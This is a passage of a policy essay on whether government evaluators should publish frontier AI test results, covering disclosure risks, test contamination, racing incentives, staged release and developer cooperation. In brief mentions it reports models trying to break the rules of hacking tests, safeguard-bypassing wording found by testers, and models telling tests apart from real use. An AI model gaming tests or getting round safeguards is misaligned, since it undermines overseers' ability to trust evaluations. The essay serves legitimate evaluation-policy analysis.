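Whether a developer can fix a fault depends on what the test exposes. A developer can retrain a model to refuse more dangerous requests, or add a filter, and the 40-fold difference suggests that these measures can be very effective. But it can't easily remove a model's ability to find flaws in software without making the model worse at programming. If the model is open-weight, the developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, although it can improve the next version. For dangerous abilities, publication is therefore more useful for warning defenders than for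 making developers change their products.

Results also have to be published quickly enough to warn customers. Leading AI companies sometimes replace their best models within two or three months, so a report published half a year after a model's release may describe a product that few customers still use. The report can still help defenders prepare, because open-weight models tend to reach similar abilities some months later.

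### Published findings on frontier models in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest case of a government test changing an AI product, the public learned of the results only after the product was fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. Publication played no part in the repair, but it gave the public some evidence that government testing was useful.

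Other safeguard fixes seem to have followed the same pattern. The UK government says the British institute's findings strengthen the safeguards of real systems and help companies decide how to release their models. Its factsheet on the *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name any system that changed, or suggest that publishing the findings led to the improvements. Companies that already receive the findings in confidence have less to learn from publication than IBM's customers did in 2018. Publication could still pressure a developer that ignored a warning.

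The effect on purchases is harder to see. Several governments, including those of Australia and Texas, banned DeepSeek's products from official devices early in 2025. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation that September, so it can't have prompted those bans. American companies were adopting more Chinese models by July 2026, despite the Commerce Secretary's warnings and CAISI's unflattering scores. They might have adopted them faster without those warnings and scores. But CAISI's report on V4 Pro may have encouraged some buyers, since CAISI found the model cheaper on most tests than a comparable American one.

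No major AI law or order from these two years clearly traces back to a published government test. The White House's June 2026 order followed Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos Preview. The British institute's findings on the model may have made the company's claims harder to dismiss as marketing, but officials had reason to worry before they read the findings.

Published results may matter more under laws that hold developers to their own promises. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those plans. Suppose a company promises extra protection for any model that can carry out a long attack on a corporate network without help. If British testers then publish a result showing that its latest model can do this, California officials could ask for proof of the extra protection. This use of published results is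 untested, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Publication has done more to expose evaluators to criticism. Because CAISI published its chart and scores for V4 Pro, The Decoder could dispute the widening gap they showed, and readers could ask how much the eight-month lag depended on the choice of tests. If CAISI had given officials only the final number, nobody outside the government could have done either.

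The British institute also exposed itself to criticism when it reported on its July 2026 hacking incident. It had already stopped the tests, but the report gave other evaluators a detailed account of what to avoid and gave Parliament a basis for asking whether the new controls work.

The institute could also measure whether publicity changes developers' behavior. In July 2026 it published how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to break the rules of hacking tests. It could run the same tests on those companies' next models and on models from developers it did not name. To avoid the main weakness of Raji and Buolamwini's comparison, it would need to test the unnamed developers' models now and keep the scores private until the follow-up. If the named companies then improved more than the others, that would be better evidence than anyone has today that publication makes frontier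 developers fix their models.

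## What publishing results can damage and how to limit it

A report that warns hospitals about a model's hacking ability also reaches people who might attack them. Publication can also spoil a test for future use, encourage investors to fund faster development, or lead buyers to trust a model too much. Most of this damage comes from particular details, so an evaluator can often leave those out and still publish the result.

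### Attackers and rival states

Suppose a criminal gang wants to break into hospital networks and has six AI models to choose from. Testing all six properly would take weeks. If a government evaluator publishes a ranking of the models' hacking ability, along with the hours its experts needed to defeat each model's safeguards, the gang can choose the most useful one without testing them all. A rival state might learn from the same report that AI can now carry out an attack the state had thought impossible, and start building a model that can do it.

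Even a report without technical details could make people aware of a way to misuse AI. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, calls this an "attention hazard" and covers it alongside dangerous information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) similarly warns that an estimate of the risk from a specific misuse could give someone a reason to seek unauthorized access to a model.

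How much attackers gain from published results depends on what they already know. Before a model's release, only the developer and its testers may know what it can do, but attackers can't use it unless they steal it. After release, anyone with an account can try it. Skilled gangs would probably find the best model anyway, so a ranking mainly saves them time. Less skilled criminals have more to gain, especially from a list of models with weak safeguards.

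The British results for Mythos Preview show that a careful report can help defenders while giving criminals little they can use. Anthropic had already announced the model's hacking ability, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave defenders a way to check Anthropic's claims. It reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The post gave no instructions for an attack, and it advised organizations to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

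Secrecy about what AI can do also tends not to last. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend. GPT-5.5 was on public sale within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. A specific weakness can stay secret longer, until someone else finds it or the developer fixes it.

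Rival states can learn little from a score alone about how to build a better model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) similarly argues that joint work on evaluations is unlikely to advance the frontier, because evaluations mostly measure systems instead of improving them. Hacking tests are an exception, since they can contain sensitive knowledge. For example, a test that simulates an attack on a power grid could reveal which of the grid's weaknesses the government knows about. That is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the score.

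Withholding results harms defenders, because a water company that hasn't heard about a new kind of attack has little reason to spend money on preventing it. The timing of a warning matters most for open-weight models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

### Open procedures and secret questions

Publishing a test's questions can ruin it through contamination. Esposito and Zhang add this problem to their model of benchmark validity with an equation that can be simplified to

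next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + A

Here δ is the share of validity that a test loses in a year, and A is the validity that its makers add by renewing it. Publishing the questions raises δ, because models see the answers and developers tune their products to the format. Esposito and Zhang expect publishing the procedures to raise A, because outsiders can then hold the testers to account. These procedures include who governs the test, how the testers recruit question-writers and check for contamination, and when they retire old questions.

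Suppose a test loses 10% of its validity a year if its questions are secret and 40% if they are public. Its makers add 15 points a year if their procedures are open and 10 if they are not. Validity eventually settles at A/δ, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss:

| | Secret questions | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open procedures | 150 | 37.5 |
| Secret procedures | 100 | 25 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real effects. The directions of the effects also follow from Esposito and Zhang's assumptions. Their equations leave out one benefit of public questions, which is that outsiders can find the ones with wrong answers. Secrecy is best for a new and difficult test that models could quickly memorize. Once models have mastered a test, secrecy protects little, and its makers might as well publish it.

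Outsiders can still check much of an evaluation when the actual test questions stay secret, by reading sample questions, studying task-by-task results and comparing the scores with those of human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a checklist called STREAM, which sets out what third parties need to know about a test. The paper argues that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements, which matters because testing before release can be rushed.

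Before testing begins, an evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of its question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluator retires and publishes the questions, readers can confirm that they are the ones it used. Until then, readers can't judge whether the questions were fair, so someone independent has to read them in confidence.

### Investment and racing

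Some critics object to publishing capability results at all, because good scores attract money and rivals. Their main example is a chart by the nonprofit METR that shows the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores and that Wall Street investors studied the chart closely.

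*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, points out that the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's chart when it called long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that chips would improve at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called that prediction self-fulfilling, because each company feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with the curve. If METR's chart works the same way, it may be speeding up the progress it was meant to warn about. A contributor to *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* adds that benchmarks help developers measure their own progress better.

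Paul Christiano, who later joined the American testing center, made the best-known case for sharing such information anyway. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argues that much of the danger from AI comes from people underestimating it. A developer that underestimates its model may guard it too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

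He accepted that published results would also speed up AI development, but gave several reasons to expect a small effect:

- The people most eager to build larger models were already short of computing power and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm would achieve less and less.
- People who work with models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders, including governments.
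- Earlier investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later, when time is more valuable.

Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, progress would be half a day slower later. He thought an extra day once AI systems are very powerful was probably worth two days now, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study. On those figures, the half day regained later would make up for the day lost now. His range for the time regained ran from nothing to 0.9 days, so the whole day could be lost or there could be a clear gain.

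His overall "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He had helped start METR's predecessor and was writing at its request, though he spoke only for himself. The estimate covers the risk of AI taking control from people, so it is of little use for judging whether a report would help a criminal.

One commenter on Christiano's post worried at the time that developers would compete for the highest score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. An evaluator replied that the team had so far reported how many agents completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR later published scores for individual models, and the rivalry The Star described is much like the one the commenter feared.

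Another commenter disputed Christiano's view that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Christiano had in mind agents that break a problem into steps people can follow. The commenter expected developers to train agents directly on complicated tasks, which would make the agents much harder to audit, but still thought that sharing capability results was good overall. A different commenter pointed out that the case for better public understanding doesn't depend on agents being safe.

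The half-day estimate looks weaker now than in 2023 because it assumed that few people were investing in agents, and developers now invest heavily in them. Christiano noted that the benefit would shrink or reverse in fields that already had a lot of money. His point about insiders has held up better. As a reply in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work* puts it, developers have their own internal tests, so public ones mainly help everyone else.

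Nobody has shown how much investment METR's chart caused. One reader of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that the chart came out in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models in its trend. The chart could have influenced spending since then, but Sequoia might have backed agents without it.

Theory also gives no general answer about whether publishing results makes racing more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled developers who can cut corners on safety to get ahead. If the developer with more ability is almost certain to win, telling close rivals where they stand is the most dangerous policy, because a small edge decides the race. If luck matters more, keeping abilities private is more dangerous, since a developer may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. When luck matters most of all, cutting corners isn't worth it, and the race is safe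 whether or not abilities are public. The researchers caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

A laboratory game gives some reason to worry about rankings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a race took more risks. The game was short and simple, and the researchers had not planned the analyses behind this finding in advance. They also left the study of transparency to later work, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the players' positions would have made them act more safely.

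If a government kept its capability results secret, AI capabilities would still be publicized, because companies publish their own results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks, and that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. A public evaluator can therefore add more information, and do less to intensify the AI race, by publishing tests of safeguards and specific dangers instead of another general ranking. Hacking scores remain a difficult case, because publishing a high score warns people about the model but also advertises it.

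### False reassurance and training for the test

People may mistake a preliminary result for a certificate of safety. Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no serious weakness in three days of trying to get a model to help with nerve agents. The developer then advertises the model as "government-tested", and a buyer assumes it is safe, although the evaluator never said so.

The British institute handled a similar problem well in its report on Mythos Preview. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want evaluators to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried before they can judge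 such a claim, and a report that finds no dangerous ability usually contains less information that needs to be withheld.

Readers can also conclude too much from a small test. *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". Margins of error would help, but researchers often leave them out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

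Once a score matters, developers may train for it. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If an evaluator publishes how often models refuse a fixed list of criminal requests, a developer can train its model to refuse requests that look like those on the list. The score might rise from 80% to 99% while the model still complies with a reworded request. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company's incentive to influence a test grows with the rewards for a high score, so a ranking that decides government contracts would need more protection than one that only researchers read.

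Keeping questions secret and changing them regularly makes this kind of training harder. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, also advise reporting a model's abilities, its resistance to misuse and its developer's openness separately, rather than combining them into a single safety score. A developer then couldn't make up for weak safeguards with good paperwork.

### Choosing what to hold back and for how long

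The simplest protection is to delay publication. An evaluator can hold a capability score until the model's release and hold the details of a weakness until someone has fixed it. The delay needs a deadline, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem. For specific weaknesses, the Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing more widely after a repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will be almost six times as long after a year, so the score should come out much sooner than the details.

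Evaluators can warn hospitals without showing criminals which model to use by publishing only a score aggregated across models, but they then lose the benefits of naming the developer.

An evaluator can redact only the dangerous parts of a report and publish the rest. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a sample biology question with the name of the virus removed. If a report contains too much sensitive material to redact, the evaluator can publish a summary and put the rest in a confidential annex. Security agencies and vetted researchers could read the annex and check whether it supports the summary. However, if developers can veto the choice of researchers, the harshest critics may never see the evidence. Developers will also want to keep trade secrets out of the annex.

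All of these methods let the evaluator decide what to withhold, and it may be tempted to hide its own mistakes or protect an ally. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could read the full record, then state publicly how many findings remain secret, the general reasons for the secrecy, and whether the summary is fair. As far as outsiders can tell, the secret American framework for testing models has no such check.

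### Warning defenders first

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that people who can act on evidence of dangerous abilities receive it before the public does. Those who discover an ability, called "finders", could be company staff, government evaluators or independent researchers. They would report to a coordinator in the US government, and the coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", such as agencies and AI companies.

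In the memo's example, a company finds that an unfinished model can break into simulated computer systems by itself. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms that the model can find flaws in some older systems. The agency then arranges for operators of critical infrastructure to use the model to find and patch their own flaws. This works as a defense only because the operators get to use the model's ability before attackers do.

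The proposed office would cost $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. A longer version of the proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), notes that vague definitions could lead companies to report too little, or so much that they might overwhelm the office. Many of the experts interviewed for it independently complained that existing definitions were too vague.

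The plan borrows from how security researchers report software flaws. They tell the software's maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. The comparison is imperfect because one company can often repair a flaw in its own program, whereas a model that can attack thousands of programs leaves defenders with thousands of repairs. Without a single repair to set the date of publication, the results could stay secret for a long time. The memo also proposes exempting the reports from freedom of information law, so the system would need a separate rule on when to tell the public about them.

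Developers have since built their own private channel. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum said in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its core mechanism was in place and that it aimed to share material too sensitive to publish. Hospitals and water companies did not sign the agreement, so they depend on others to pass warnings on.

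### An invented example

Imagine a government evaluator finishes testing an unreleased model on March 1. The model took control of 9 of 20 simulated water plants, in several cases by using a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that many real plants rely on. The testers also found a way to word requests that gets past the model's safeguards. The developer plans to release the model on April 1.

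The score, the software flaw and the wording carry different risks, so the evaluator can release them at different times:

| Audience | When | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | March 1 | The full record and the reasons for withholding anything |
| Cybersecurity agency | March 1 | The score, the flaw and the wording |
| Developer | March 1 | The score and the wording, but not the full set of test tasks |
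| Maker of the remote-access program | March 1 | The flaw |
| Water companies | March 8 | Advice to restrict remote access and prepare for an urgent update |
| Vetted researchers | March 15 | Methods, detailed scores and a sample of tasks, without the flaw or the wording |
| Public | April 1 | The model's name, the score, the test conditions and a notice that some details remain secret |
| Public | After both repairs, or by September 1 at the latest | The flaw and the wording, unless the reviewer publicly approves a longer delay |

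The developer receives only some of the tasks because it could train its next model on them. Water companies get advice that doesn't describe the flaw, since a message to thousands of people will probably leak. The public summary would also explain that the simulated plants had no security staff watching for intruders, and that the model's failure on the other 11 doesn't prove that real plants of those types are safe.

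The plan is harder to carry out if the developer releases the model on April 1 without fixing its safeguards. Naming the model would direct criminals to one they can misuse, but withholding its name would leave customers unaware of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance for biology favors naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help, but it also advises against publishing a finding that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase the risk.

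In this case the evaluator could publish the score and the model's name on April 1, as planned, but say nothing about the safeguards for another 30 days. Criminals could still try the model, but they would have to find the wording themselves. If the developer had done nothing by May 1, the evaluator could announce that the safeguards were weak and keep only the wording secret. Waiting would achieve much less with an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The evaluator would do better in that case to spend March helping water companies prepare.

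## Why developers resist and what could secure their cooperation

The plan for the water plants assumes that the developer hands over its model a month before release and lets the public read the score. Some developers would refuse one or the other, and an evaluator can rarely test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

Refusing a test and refusing publication are separate decisions. A developer might welcome government testers who find flaws at no charge, yet object to a public report. Another might publish its own results but keep outsiders away from its unreleased models. The common objections apply to the two decisions differently:

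| Developer's concern | A reason to refuse testing? | A reason to refuse publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable comparison with rivals | Only if the results will become public | Yes |
| Liability for known faults | Partly, since a private report can also reach a court | Yes |
| Trade secrets and theft of the model | Yes | Only for certain details |
| Delayed release | Yes | No |
| Repeated tests in several countries | Yes | No |
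| Incompetent testers | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile government | Yes | Often the opposite, since publication can expose abuse |

### Reasons to keep results private

A company that expects to do badly in a public comparison can stay out of it. Amazon's absence from NIST's face recognition tests is well documented, though its motive is uncertain. By May 2018 dozens of companies had been taking part for more than a year, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon rekognition facial recognition racial bias audit data*. The article's author asked Amazon for data on racial bias in its product, Rekognition, and received none. Amazon also stayed out of NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences.

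Amazon ran its own test of Rekognition on 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately the software classified gender, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud division, said the company was interested in helping academics develop standardized tests. But he said NIST's existing test was for a simple computer vision model.

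That objection had some technical basis, because NIST runs algorithms that vendors submit, while Amazon sells Rekognition as an online service. But many other companies managed to take part, and a later round included 1,014 algorithms from more than 300 developers, according to *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*. Whatever Amazon's reason for not taking part, buyers had to choose between the company's own favorable figures and outside audits that it disputed.

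A customer later asked on an Amazon support forum whether the company planned to have NIST test Rekognition, because many of the customer's contracts required it. The reply in *AWS Rekognition NIST* mentioned no plans and said only that Rekognition was authorized under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval program for cloud services.

A developer can also take a test and keep the result private. In early 2025 Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Scale AI would run the tests, and it said developers could "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. The company argued that this choice would remove barriers to voluntary testing, and it might have, since a bad result would carry little risk. But the government wouldn't be able to tell a developer that hid a bad result from one that had never taken the test. The terms of the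 agreement don't prove that any developer hid a result.

Fear of comparing badly with rivals is no reason to refuse a confidential test. It is also a poor argument against publishing the results, because buyers want to know which product is worse. The fear is more reasonable if the comparison is unfair, for instance because the testers drew out more of a rival model's capabilities.

Liability is a more serious worry. Suppose testers tell a developer that criminals can easily get its model to write working attack software. The developer releases the model unchanged, and someone later uses it to destroy a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers could cite the testers' report as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

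Keeping the report private would not remove this risk, because a court can order the developer to hand it over. Refusing the test would not help much either if the developer's own staff had found the same fault. The developer can protect itself better by fixing the fault before release.

Developers seldom have to explain why they withhold information, so it is hard to document how often liability is the reason. In September 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several security incidents involving its models and had not fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Liability could explain this, but so could trade secrets or security. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with new safety rules (InfoCom, *Ο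 επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). So at least one leading developer doesn't publicly demand immunity in return for testing.

### Reasons to keep testers out

Giving testers a copy of a model's parameters creates another place for thieves to steal them from. Developers take this threat seriously. InfoCom reported that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, partly to improve its protection against theft. But most evaluators don't need a copy, because they can send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

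An evaluator with that kind of access could still cause harm, as the British institute's hacking tests did in July 2026. Anthropic says it has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without hacking safeguards. This seems reasonable as long as the company applies them equally to its critics and its friends.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work closely with a company's staff. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators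 would protect the company's secrets and keep the company from treating ordinary cooperation as a leak.

Developers also worry about delays. After Trump signed the June 2026 order on AI testing, analysts said companies might fear that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could hinder innovation. He later accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for long lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

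The delay can be expensive for developers. If a company's best model keeps that position for only two or three months, a 30-day delay uses up a third to a half of that time. This assumes the model was otherwise ready for release, but developers run their own tests first, and government testers can work at the same time. A fixed deadline would limit the delay further, although a short one would also limit what testers can find.

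Anthropic's plans suggest that companies will accept longer delays if their rivals face them too. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a more capable model to help improve its next models. For now, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

Separate tests in different countries could add to the delay. When Scale made its agreement, ten countries belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes. If each wanted two weeks alone with a model, the last would finish after 20 weeks. So far this is mostly hypothetical, since only one government body outside the United States, Britain's, got early access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. Inconsistent rules are a more immediate concern. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national system, with the federal government in charge of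 testing the most advanced models.

Doubts about the testers' competence have some basis, because even specialists don't fully trust their own methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results might reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable when testers move from a single model to several AI agents working together.

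Weak science is also a problem for developers' own tests, so it doesn't justify trusting those tests instead. A dispute over settings can make a test more informative. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting rather than the 99% Amazon recommended for police work, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. Both settings were worth testing, because the stricter one would show what a careful police department could expect and the default would show what might happen if nobody changed it.

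Developers have more reason to fear a hostile government than they did a few years ago. After the Trump administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026, a company feuding with the government could reasonably worry about handing over more evidence that could be used against it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei nevertheless asked for a federal power to block dangerous models, limited to four kinds of risk and with protections against political favoritism.

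The choice of agency also affects this risk. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system was to have a civilian agency do it, mostly without classification, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A developer that fears favoritism should want the results published, because a public record would help it prove unfair treatment if officials blocked its model but allowed a rival's with a similar score.

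### Why developers often support public testing

Some developers asked for public testing before either government had a body to do it. In April 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to invest much more in NIST's work on measuring AI. Jack Clark, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, worked at Anthropic.

OpenAI defended CAISI in June 2026, when security agencies were about to take a larger role in testing. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would try to persuade Trump to put CAISI in charge of the evaluations, citing the center's "sophisticated testing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. OpenAI had worked with CAISI for years, which also gave it a practical reason to prefer the center to an unfamiliar security agency.

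Government testing can make a product more credible. A bank has little reason to trust an AI company's claims about its own security, but it may be persuaded if outside experts have attacked the product and seen the flaws fixed. This may partly explain why OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for government review. He also told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important, CBS News reported.

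Developers also get expert help at taxpayers' expense. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's own account, reports that CAISI built an attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that worked about half the time. OpenAI learned of the flaws behind the attack from people who wanted to help fix them. British and American testers also helped the company look for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

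A shared standard could save developers from running a slightly different test for every customer, and it could also burden their rivals. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). These limits would exempt most start-ups, so the rule would mainly affect Anthropic's large competitors, and those that had neglected safety would face the highest costs. Anthropic would also have to comply, so its commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposal's details but not to reject the idea.

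Public statements of support don't always predict what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. A visiting tester who gets a finished model for three weeks can measure its abilities, but an evaluator who works inside the company for a year might also notice that staff had dropped a test after a bad result.

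On September 29, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would check whether its controls worked. The accord did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which gives them a large say in how evaluators will judge them.

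Amodei went further on November 30, proposing mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators with the same access as employees. His plan would also let the government block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities.

CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay embedded evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. An evaluator who worked in Anthropic's offices and was paid by Anthropic would have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat, and might also become friends with the people they had to criticize. A pooled fund could pay the evaluators instead, and rotating them every year would make close friendships less likely.

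### Whether the support extends to publication

The companies have made much firmer promises about testing than about publishing the results. Under the September accord, outside evaluators report to a committee of the company's board, according to Business Standard. The directors can order a fix, but buyers and legislators may never learn about the problem.

Some developers support laws that require publication. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Amodei. It has also promised regular reports on its models' behavior beyond what it puts in system cards, with clear criteria for what it will report and when, though it will write those criteria itself.

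In September 2026 OpenAI backed mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The measure is part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require companies to publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed. OpenAI endorsed the audits but not the whole bill. When OpenAI defended CAISI in June, it also emphasized the quality of the center's testing more than the public's right to read the results.

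These developers therefore support publishing documents they write or redact. There is much less evidence that they would let a government publish a bad score over their objections. They also like to choose their testers. In early September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. That same day, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Washington's role complicated the British case, but the company could still decide which evaluators to admit.

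### Terms that could make cooperation easier

**Confidentiality.** Developers have a fair claim to protect their trade secrets and the design of their safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would let them make auditors read documents on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. But strict terms can ruin an evaluation, because a tester who can't keep any records may be unable to prove later what the model did. The bill partly addresses this by requiring licensed evaluators of the largest developers to describe any material limit on their access.

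**A right to comment.** A developer can often spot a genuine mistake, such as a wrong setting, so it should see the report before the public does. If it can also veto publication, it will have most reason to do so when the results are worst. The FRONTIER Act offers a timetable that a government evaluator could copy:

1. The evaluator sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before officials see it.
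2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. The evaluator has another seven days to judge whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer makes the redactions, but only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and it must justify them. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Commerce Department would then have 30 days to review it. A government evaluator could keep more control by making the redactions itself after hearing from the developer.

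Several governments could accept one evaluation instead of each repeating it. Scale proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, in which developers would test once and share the results with institutes around the world. This would reduce delays, but if developers could choose the country, they might choose the one with the easiest tests. To prevent this, governments could require the same minimum tests everywhere and rerun a sample. Each government would still need its own testers for secret subjects, such as weaknesses in its power grid.

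**Public purchasing.** A government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer submits it for testing and accepts publication of the scores. Amazon kept its face recognition service, Rekognition, out of NIST's voluntary tests but obtained the security approval that federal agencies look for in cloud services, which is some evidence that purchasing rules influence companies. The pressure is weaker on a developer that sells little to governments, and almost nonexistent on a foreign company that gives its model away. The conditions should be public and the same for every seller, or officials could use them to punish a company they disliked.

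### What the laws and bills require

Only a legal duty reaches a developer that turns down all these offers. The main laws and bills differ greatly in whether they require outside testing:

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Testing or audit | Publication |
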